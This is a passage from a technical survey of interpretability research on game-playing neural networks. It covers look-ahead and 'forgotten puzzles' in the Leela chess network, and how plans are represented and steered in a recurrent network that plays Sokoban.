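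The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that Matryoshka does better when the true features form a hierarchy. The list of pieces and squares has almost no hierarchy, which could explain why Matryoshka didn't get better board scores. The size of the network may also matter. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka's advantage on one of the tests that Chanin rejects disappeared on Pythia-160M, a smaller language model that is still several times the size of the chess network.

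Chess could supply an answer key in which some facts are special cases of others. For example, "White has a knight on f3" implies "White has a piece on f3", and a check by a rook is a kind of check. A program could compute these facts for every position. Before grading an autoencoder, researchers could use linear probes to find which of the facts the network represents.

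## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

A chess engine can work out the best continuation from a position several moves deep, so researchers can test whether a network's activations represent moves that nobody has played yet. The main case is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program built around a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that in some positions the network represents the move it would make after the opponent's reply, and that this representation affects the move it chooses now.

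Earlier work on chess networks had looked for concepts instead of future moves. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes to predict ideas from human chess theory, such as the safety of the king. The correct values came from formulas that conventional engines use to score these ideas. The probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the network's internal activations than from its input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes extracting concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and teaching them to four leading grandmasters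 through puzzles. Neither project tested specifically for look-ahead inside the network.

### A network with one position per square

Leela normally combines its network with a separate search, which uses the network to decide which continuations to explore. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached a Lichess rating above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

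The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and any square can receive information from any other. It gets the current position as input, whereas Othello-GPT has to reconstruct it. The input also labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's, which Othello-GPT had to learn to do.

The output follows the board too. For every square, the network computes one vector for a piece leaving it and another for a piece arriving:

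score of a move = (departure vector of its source square) · (arrival vector of its target square)

The score of a pawn move from e2 to e4 therefore depends directly on the final activations at only those two squares. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a recent form of this design, which added over 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and brought it tournament wins over Stockfish. They argue that using squares as tokens makes a chess network easier to interpret, because researchers can trace activations to particular squares.

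An earlier Leela network produced the training data by searching many positions, and the new network learned to predict how often the search would explore each move. The training targets therefore came from looking ahead, but nobody specified how the network should predict them in a single pass.

The original network receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one. This would have complicated experiments that alter the board, so Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to give the same answers without the earlier positions. The modified network plays equally well. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later obtained similar results from the original network with its full history, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced the look-ahead.

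### Puzzles with a known best line

The external check is a collection of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation. The researchers count each player's turn as a separate move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's follow-up is the third.

In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file (the column at the edge of the board). White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. To solve the puzzle, the network has to choose the knight move from the starting position alone. If the game continues, the network receives the next position as a new input and can't carry over a plan from the previous turn.

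Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would fail. They compared Leela with a much smaller network of 390,000 parameters and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The small network gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

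About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. Most of the excluded puzzles were too easy for the small network. Leela had to find the whole line for a puzzle to be kept, so the engine's line is also the one Leela would play and is a fair standard for judging a probe.

### Patching one square at a time

For activation patching, the researchers needed a nearly identical board on which the winning move no longer works. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network's, then chose the one that changed the small network's output least. A new enemy pawn attacking the winning move's target square would usually fail this test, because even the small network would respond to it.

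In the example, the variant differs on h6, a square on the file that the rook needs. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the variant. The square with the largest effect depended on the layer:

| Layers | Most important square | Its place in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two boards differ here |
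| Middle | h4 | The rook will give checkmate here |
| Late | g6 | The knight moves here now |

The results for h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two runs differ only on h6 at first, and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6 at the end. The h4 result is more surprising, since neither the knight nor the pawn that takes it goes there, and the rook will get there only on White's next turn.

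The same pattern held across the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where p is its probability:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 other squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's target, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison is strict because the most important square is chosen separately for each puzzle.

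The choice of the knight move therefore depends on information stored at h4. But patching replaces everything at h4 that differs between the two boards, so it doesn't show what that information is. The information might be that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, or only that the h-file is a promising line of attack.

Patching the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, but the network may still take that reply into account. If patching removed the information that Black can take the knight, the knight move would look no worse, so we would not expect its probability to fall.

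### From the rook's square to the knight's

If h4 holds information about the rook's move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6, where the network scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time".

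Setting this single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so generic damage can't explain why this one matters so much. The timing also fits the patching results, since g6 becomes more important than h4 after layer 12.

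In most puzzles, however, removing the weight had a smaller effect, so the network must often have other ways to find the move. Sandmann and colleagues found part of the explanation in puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but then answers wrongly. They examined the second-to-last layer in cases where it still ranked the correct move first and patching had shown signs of look-ahead. Cutting the link in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these cases. Also cutting it in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%.

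### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

Other heads may help compute what a piece could do after its next move. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention weights and found 22 heads that mainly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that mainly connect squares a bishop's move apart and 29 for rook moves. They suspected that if the third move brings a rook to a square, the rook heads pass on information about what the rook would attack from there.

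To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the example, the rook heads would then be able to send information from h4 only to d4. The actual test used only puzzles with longer lines, where the third move has further consequences, so it excluded the example, which ends in checkmate on that move.

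The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This is good evidence that the network uses something specific to that piece on that square. But the rook heads probably also do simpler work on the current position, and the test interrupts any such work involving the same square.

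### Reading the third move with a probe

The patching results don't show whether the activations specify the third move. Jenner and colleagues tested this with a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its weights. It takes the target square of the first move, a, from the network's output and compares the activations there with those at every square y:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_a) + c

P(third move lands on y) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_z exp(score(z))

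Here h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce this list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe is bilinear, meaning its score multiplies the activations of two squares together and is linear in each. In the example, it compares g6 with all 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score. Another probe of the same form starts from h4 and should identify the square the piece comes from, d4.

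The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe identified the target square of the third move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe was 15% accurate. Sandmann and colleagues obtained 90% accuracy on 23,601 puzzles that the original network solves.

The random network is a necessary but weak control. It shows that the probe can't predict the third move from a scrambled copy of the board, but the probe might still predict a likely follow-up from what the trained network represents about the current position alone. A stronger baseline would predict the third move from features such as which squares a rook can reach and how exposed the king is, just as Garg's baseline for Othello predicts the board without flipping any discs.

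The interventions make this explanation less likely, because patching the square that the probe identifies has an unusually large effect. Together, the tests show that Leela's activations contain information that identifies the third move, and that its choice of first move depends on information at the third move's target square.

### How selective the puzzles are

The puzzles make up 2.5% of the original collection, which contains only positions with a tactical solution. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it always does. Because the experiment leaves out puzzles that Leela fails, it also can't show whether look-ahead leads to a correct answer.

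Removing the puzzles that a small network with 390,000 parameters can solve doesn't exclude every rule of thumb. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned far more patterns.

The filters also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Jenner and colleagues separately analysed puzzles where these squares match and puzzles where they differ. They found most of the same effects in both groups, but the effects were weaker where the squares differed. L12H12 was an exception, because in the puzzles with different squares, zeroing the link between the two target squares had less effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The head may do something else in those puzzles.

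### Different positions, different heads

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this variation more closely in the same network. He labelled each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land, giving a new digit to each new square. The example puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. Patching the attention heads gave different results for the four types of three-move puzzle:

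| Type | Where the moves land | Heads with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's square, the third move elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands on the reply's square | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

In the 112 puzzles, the link in L12H12 mattered especially when the line ended in checkmate. The knight and rook example therefore belongs to the group with the clearest evidence, and one shouldn't expect the same mechanism in a typical position. Another head, L12H17, carries information from later squares to earlier ones, mainly in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

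Cruz also looked further ahead. He used lines of five moves from the existing puzzles and collected about 2,200 puzzles with seven, for which he had to relax the filters. Seven moves here means the player's current move, three more by the same player and three replies. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely:

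- It was large in type 11223, where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, twice in a row, and the fifth move lands somewhere new.
- It was moderate in type 11234, where the opponent's second reply lands on a new square and the fifth move on another.
- It was barely visible in type 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square that the opponent has just moved to.

The third move shows the same order of effects in types 112, 123 and 122. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances, and that these depend more on the pattern of squares than on how far ahead the moves are. Head L12H12 often fits this view, since it can also carry information from the fifth move's square to the first's. Some types don't fit, including 12334, where the head links the first and third moves although the pattern predicts a link from the fifth.

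The evidence for the seventh move is thin. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe predicts the square only slightly better than it does on a random network. Cruz found traces of look-ahead up to seven moves, but this doesn't show that Leela reliably calculates that far.

Probes also recovered the opponent's replies from the network's activations with high accuracy. But patching the squares of those replies had little direct effect, so these experiments don't show that the network uses this information.

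### One line or several

Chess programs usually search by following several lines of play and comparing the resulting positions. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line, so they call their finding look-ahead and leave open whether the network searches.

Cruz looked for positions in which Leela assigns each of two moves a probability of at least 30%. Both moves had to lead to a clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. He excluded checkmates because the network seems to process them differently. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

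Cruz compared two lines of play that begin with different moves, using altered boards on which both first moves become worse, and patched one square at a time. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move, so Leela appears to represent the continuation of both lines. In attention head L12H12, information flowed from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines.

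This isn't yet evidence that the network compares the two outcomes. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that makes the bishop move less likely tends to make the knight move more likely. The network could produce the same result by scoring each move separately, using what it represents about that move's continuation. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group for which Cruz shows detailed results.

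Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more evidence of separate scoring in BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with a similar sparse module, then measured how much each feature influenced the two most probable moves. On average, the 100 most influential features for one move overlapped with those for the other by only 7%. The overlap fell to 1.6% when one move was clearly more probable. In those positions, removing a feature also changed later features for the same move far more than those for the other move. The output layer favors this separation because it scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

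### Calculation or recognition

No one has fully explained how Leela arrives at the later move. It might work out the position after the pawn takes the knight, or it might recognise the arrangement of pieces and mark the rook's square as part of a familiar pattern. Cruz says he can't tell from his experiments whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz's results give some support to each. Mechanisms that work the same way for the third and fifth moves are more general than a list of memorised tricks, but heads that respond mainly to sacrifices or checkmates resemble specialised detectors. Cruz also composed puzzles in which either of two first moves forces checkmate on the next turn, a situation he found nowhere in the four million Lichess puzzles. Leela sometimes chose neither move, even in simple positions where a procedure that reliably followed every forcing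 line would have found both checkmates. In one of these failures, L12H12 still linked the squares of both checkmates, though weakly.

Lin and colleagues traced one case in more detail. In a position with the same winning moves, knight to g6 and rook to h4, BT4 had a group of active features at h4 that represented attacks by the rook. Later features, including one in layer 14, carried this information to g6. The g6 square also carried the information that Black's pawn on h7 could capture there. To build such a trace, Lin and colleagues remove features one at a time and keep those that most affect the move's probability, so the trace reflects what the network uses. The trace also identifies what the information at h4 is about, which patching alone could not do.

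The researchers checked some of the features' names with rules that a program can apply to the board. For tactical features, the rules held in 64.5% to 98.3% of activations. The replacement modules also reproduce the original layers imperfectly, so a trace may miss part of the computation.

One of the checked features shows how hard it is to separate calculation from recognition. It responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, even if one or two pieces are in the way. On the example board, Black's pawn on h7 blocks the h-file. A similar feature for the player's own rook could mark h4 as a square for attack despite the pawn, so the network may not need to represent the pawn's capture to mark h4.

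## Chess puzzles that Leela solves internally and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show what happens inside the network when it plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in a paper first posted in August 2025. They found thousands of "forgotten puzzles", in which the winning move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. In most of these, Leela shows the same signs of look-ahead as in the puzzles it solves, so it can represent a winning line and still play a different move.

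### Reading a move from every layer

To apply the logit lens, researchers pass the activations after some layer to the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. In a language model, this gives the word that the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. In Leela, the output stage uses all 64 squares, so the lens gives a probability for every legal move.

Skipping layers is simple in most current language models, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. To skip a layer, researchers treat what it adds as zero. Leela also rescales the stream after every addition:

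after attention = rescale(2.34 × old stream + attention output)

new stream = rescale(2.34 × after attention + MLP output)

Jumping straight from layer 5 to the output would skip all the later rescaling, so the output stage would receive numbers in a form it was not trained on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and MLP outputs of the later layers to zero but keep the rescaling steps. They leave out the learned constants that each of these steps also adds. Putting the constants back changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. Their lens has no trained parts of its own, which is an advantage here. Researchers train some newer lenses to reproduce a network's final output, and this would tend to hide any disagreement between an intermediate layer and the output.

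To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers held a tournament in which each layer played its top-ranked move. (Leela's 15 layers count from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.) The Elo rating was 351 for the input alone, 993 after layer 5, and only 1082 after layer 10, then rose to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network. The intermediate readings therefore play weak but real chess. Until about layer 12, they rank the moves very differently from the final output, yet are about as confident. Leela keeps reordering the candidate moves rather than picking one early and becoming surer of it.

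### A queen sacrifice that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can win by taking on f1 with the queen, which gives check. White recaptures, and Black's rook gives checkmate on d1. Leela retreats the queen to c8 instead and loses. The table compares this with the knight sacrifice on g6 from the previous section, which Leela finds.

| Reading | Knight to g6 (solved) | Queen takes f1 (forgotten) | Queen to c8 (played instead) |
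|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 0.5% | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| After layer 6 | 0.8% | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| After layer 9 | 14.7% | 56.1% | 0.03% |
| After layer 12 | 53.1% | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| After layer 13 | 33.2% | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Output | 70.7% | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The queen sacrifice already ranks first after layer 0, which is surely too early for the network to have worked out the checkmate. The layer seems to favour captures in general, since the sacrifice and three losing queen captures share 98% of the probability. The sacrifice's rise from 60% after layer 11 to 88% after layer 12 is better evidence that the network looks ahead, because layer 12 contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. When Sandmann and colleagues set that one link to zero, the sacrifice's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%, so part of the 5.8% depended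 on the rook's later move.

Leela's second output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In the puzzle position, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning. That estimate rises to 99.8% after the sacrifice and falls to 0.3% after the queen's retreat. Its estimates distinguish the good move from the bad one, but only when someone plays each move and runs the network on the resulting position.

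### How often it happens

Sandmann and colleagues applied the earlier filters for difficult puzzles with forced replies and obtained 23,601 that Leela solves and 8,648 that it forgets. A puzzle counts as forgotten if it meets two conditions. The correct first move must rank first at some intermediate layer but not at the output, and Leela must give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves have been played, so it can finish the combination if someone else starts it.

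This definition is generous, since there are 14 intermediate layers and a sacrifice may rank first at an early one merely because it is a capture. But the right move often still ranks first near the end of the network, in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13 and in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step. In the latter group, only the final MLP moves it out of first place.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head favours the position after the right move. As in the example, this evaluation and the network's wrong move come from different inputs. On average, the value head puts the chance of winning at 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the right move.

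The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces it with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which usually works well but overrides the solution in these positions. The percentages alone are weak evidence for this, because the filters already favour puzzles with sacrifices and most legal moves in a typical position are quiet, so mistakes would tend to look cautious anyway.

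The last layer also helps more often than it hurts, even on these difficult puzzles. In the puzzles that Leela solves, the right move ranks first after layer 13 only 76.7% of the time, so the last layer moves the solution into first place in about 5,500 puzzles. It moves the solution out of first place in about 3,800.

Leela makes these mistakes because of how it generalises from the positions it saw in training, not because its training targets missed the sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that produces those targets on every puzzle. In the forgotten puzzles, the search spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of cases. Such positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the network would have learned to play the solution.

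Search largely fixes this problem. With search switched on, the complete chess program played the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine eight positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048.

### Look-ahead in the failed puzzles

Earlier tests of look-ahead measured how much an intervention lowers the odds of the correct move. These tests still work when Leela plays a different move, because the correct move usually keeps some probability (the median is 15.9%), and interfering with look-ahead should reduce that probability if part of it comes from look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues changed one rule for choosing the altered boards. The original rule required the correct move's probability to fall below 10%, but in these puzzles it may already be that low, so they instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

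The results resembled those for the solved puzzles:

- Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles that suited this test, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects of patching a random square.
- Zeroing the link in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
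- Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may simply be harder to read.

Four other heads from Cruz's study were also tested. Two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved like L12H12. The other two, which matter most when all three moves land on one square, had no visible effect.

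The activations in forgotten puzzles thus usually contain the later move, and this information supports the correct first move. It is harder to show that look-ahead is why the correct move ranked first. The best evidence comes from cutting the links in L12H12 and L13H3, as in the previous section, but in all 3,781 puzzles where the correct move still ranks first after layer 13, whether or not patching had shown look-ahead. Cutting both links displaced the move from first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, or about 1,200. Cutting the strongest other link in each head displaced it in 8.4%, so the general effect of cutting a link doesn't explain around 900 of the cases.

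Sandmann and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. They conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles. That fairly describes the puzzles as a group, but in any single puzzle the right move may have ranked first for a simpler reason than look-ahead, as it did after layer 0 in the example.

### Steering Leela away from caution

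To test their explanation, Sandmann and colleagues first measured how cautious each layer's moves are. They used the formulas with which Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, scores features of a position such as the safety of a king. For each feature, they calculated how much a layer's choice of moves would change the score on average:

preference = Σ over legal moves (probability of the move × change in the score)

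If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that makes the player's king 10 points safer and 30% to one that makes it 20 points less safe, the layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

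They then looked for directions in the activations that strengthen or weaken these preferences at the output. They calculated the directions from ordinary games, not puzzles, and added them to the activations at all 64 squares. The best setting acted after layer 13 and reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set, which had not been used to choose the setting.

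Several results favour the explanation that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. Steering in 50 random directions helped much less. The researchers also chose the feature, layer and strength using half of the general puzzles and tested them on the other half. In all 200 random splits, the best choice was a safety feature. Steering after layer 2 worked nearly as well as steering after layer 13, and about three quarters of its effect on the recovered puzzles appeared only in the last layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens a late override instead of helping earlier layers find the move.

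However, puzzles are a biased test of whether caution causes the mistakes. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so making Leela more aggressive would improve its score whatever the cause. The same steering setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. By the reported figures, these make up nearly half of the 519 gains. They had no earlier solution to restore, so steering must do something besides removing an override.

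The safety features might also work only because they pick out captures and checks. Sandmann and colleagues found that features that better distinguish these moves tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Three of the four safety features worked clearly better than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the safety of Leela's own king, worked only slightly better. Move type therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

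The experiment makes it likely that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it doesn't establish that caution is the main cause. It also doesn't show how the final MLP demotes the right move, which Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet describe. Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails would provide a stricter test. If the steered network played those sacrifices too, steering would have made it more willing to sacrifice whether or not the sacrifice works, instead of restoring the solution it had computed. The forgetting also appears in Leela networks of other sizes, but the interventions cover only one network.

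### Confirmed plans and wrong moves

The engine's best line doesn't depend on what Leela plays, so researchers can use it to confirm that the network represents a winning continuation even when it plays a losing move. The network's own accuracy can't replace this check. If researchers had no engine and assumed that the network represents a solution only when it plays it, they would underrate a good method, because they would count a probe's correct reading as a false alarm whenever Leela solved a puzzle internally but played the wrong move.

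In the queen sacrifice, Leela's network represents the rook's later move and uses it, since cutting the link makes the sacrifice less likely. Other factors still outweigh it, so a confirmed plan is not enough to safely predict Leela's move.

Forgotten puzzles also complicate the grading of interpretability methods, because Leela would not play the engine's line. A method that recovered the continuation Leela predicts after its own move would score zero against the engine's line, even though it might have found the plan behind the move. Leela might represent both lines at once, since Cruz found signs of two continuations in positions with two good moves. The tests on forgotten puzzles checked only for the engine's line. A fair test would also check for the line that follows Leela's own move, which researchers could obtain by letting the network play both sides from there.

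## Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers can read a plan from the activations of a network that plays the puzzle Sokoban and compare it with the moves the network goes on to make. With Leela, they could check a plan only against the engine's best line, which Leela doesn't always play. They have also traced in the Sokoban network's weights much of the procedure that builds the plan, and nobody has done this for Leela.

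### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse to get them onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area.

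In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in such puzzles without a built-in planner. Programs like AlphaZero combine a network with a hand-written search procedure. Guez and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, in which a network tries moves and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost a little for every step. It had no simulator for testing moves before making them.

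The design is called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its best-known version has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a number, a layer applies a small set of weights, called a kernel, to the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The kernel is the same everywhere on the board. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Unlike Leela, it keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can carry a plan forward.

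DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It also handled levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four. It solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when the experimenters held the player still at the start, so that the network processed the same board several times. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour of this kind. But a set of learned rules of thumb might also work better with more processing, so the behaviour doesn't show that the network contains a plan.

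### Comparing a plan with later moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for two facts about every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". Nobody knows the answers until the game is over, when they can be read exactly from the record of moves.

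A probe's reading of a bad plan counts as correct here if the network carries out the plan, which is right if the question is what the network will do. Whether the plan is good can be checked separately against the rules, by seeing if the planned pushes bring every box to a target. Bush and colleagues did this by eye on selected levels. They often found complete solutions early in the game, but also plans with a few wrong or missing steps. The check against later moves can also mark a correct reading as wrong, if the network drops the plan halfway.

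The linear probes take as input the network's activations at one square or a block of nine squares, and the control probes take the same squares of the board itself. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four directions, with the network's activations taken from its second layer.

| Fact | Squares read | From the network | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
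| Next push of a box | 9 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Player's next approach | 1 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Player's next approach | 9 | 0.86 | 0.35 |

The control is weak because one square of the board reveals almost nothing about the rest, while even an untrained network would mix in information from neighbouring squares. Repeating the test during training gives better evidence. The scores rose over the first 50 million steps, so the network learned at least part of what the probes read. The table also shows that reading nine squares of the network instead of one hardly improves the scores, which suggests that the network stores its plan square by square.

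Bush and colleagues also tried labels for the player's action at each of the next ten steps. Probes for these did only slightly better than the control, even though they could read a whole layer. The plan is more like a map with arrows than a timed list of moves. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a researcher who tried only the more obvious labels would have missed the plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues measured how far ahead the map reaches. They trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters and tested it on the hardest standard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution of an ordinary level takes 30 steps.

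### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the player walks the route to reach the boxes, and in others the player pushes a box along it to a target. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the right move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random directions of similar size as the control.

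| Layer edited | Walking route | Random | Box route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so a comparison with only one random set would have been misleading. Still, general damage can't explain the results, because a damaged network would rarely finish the level. The experimenters also marked only the first step of the long route. The network supplied the rest, and in the examples shown, the plan read from its activations changed to match that route.

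The same method can improve the network's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the obvious first push, moving a box onto a nearby target, blocks a corridor to another box. The network fails all of them unless it gets extra thinking time. Adding the direction for a step into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

These were simple levels made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues intervened at 24,000 points in hard levels to make the network push a box in a different direction, and succeeded 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, which the network tends to avoid regardless of the edit. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without trapping the box. For the player's own steps, it was only 20.7%. The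 network seems to plan mainly where to push the boxes and to work out the player's steps from that.

### Pacing

The plan also improves with more computation time. In Bush and colleagues' network, it matched the later moves more closely with almost every extra tick of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels that the network solved only with these steps, it pushed the first box onto its target about four steps too early without them.

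They also found that the network sometimes makes time for itself. The player walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step costs points. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first five steps. At the start of a loop, the plan tends to be poor, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at similar moments in other games. It then improves by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. By itself this is weak evidence, since a poor plan has more room to improve, but three experiments support the idea that the loops buy computing time:

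- Six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops.
- When the experimenters replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the player made the same moves as before for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They retrained the network with the option of standing still at a lower cost than walking. Standing still replaced much of the looping, and the total number of idle steps stayed about the same.

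The loops therefore serve as waiting time, and training favoured them because they prevent mistakes that can't be undone. The network may not represent stalling, however, since a probe for whether the player was in a loop scored only 31%.

### Plans under revision

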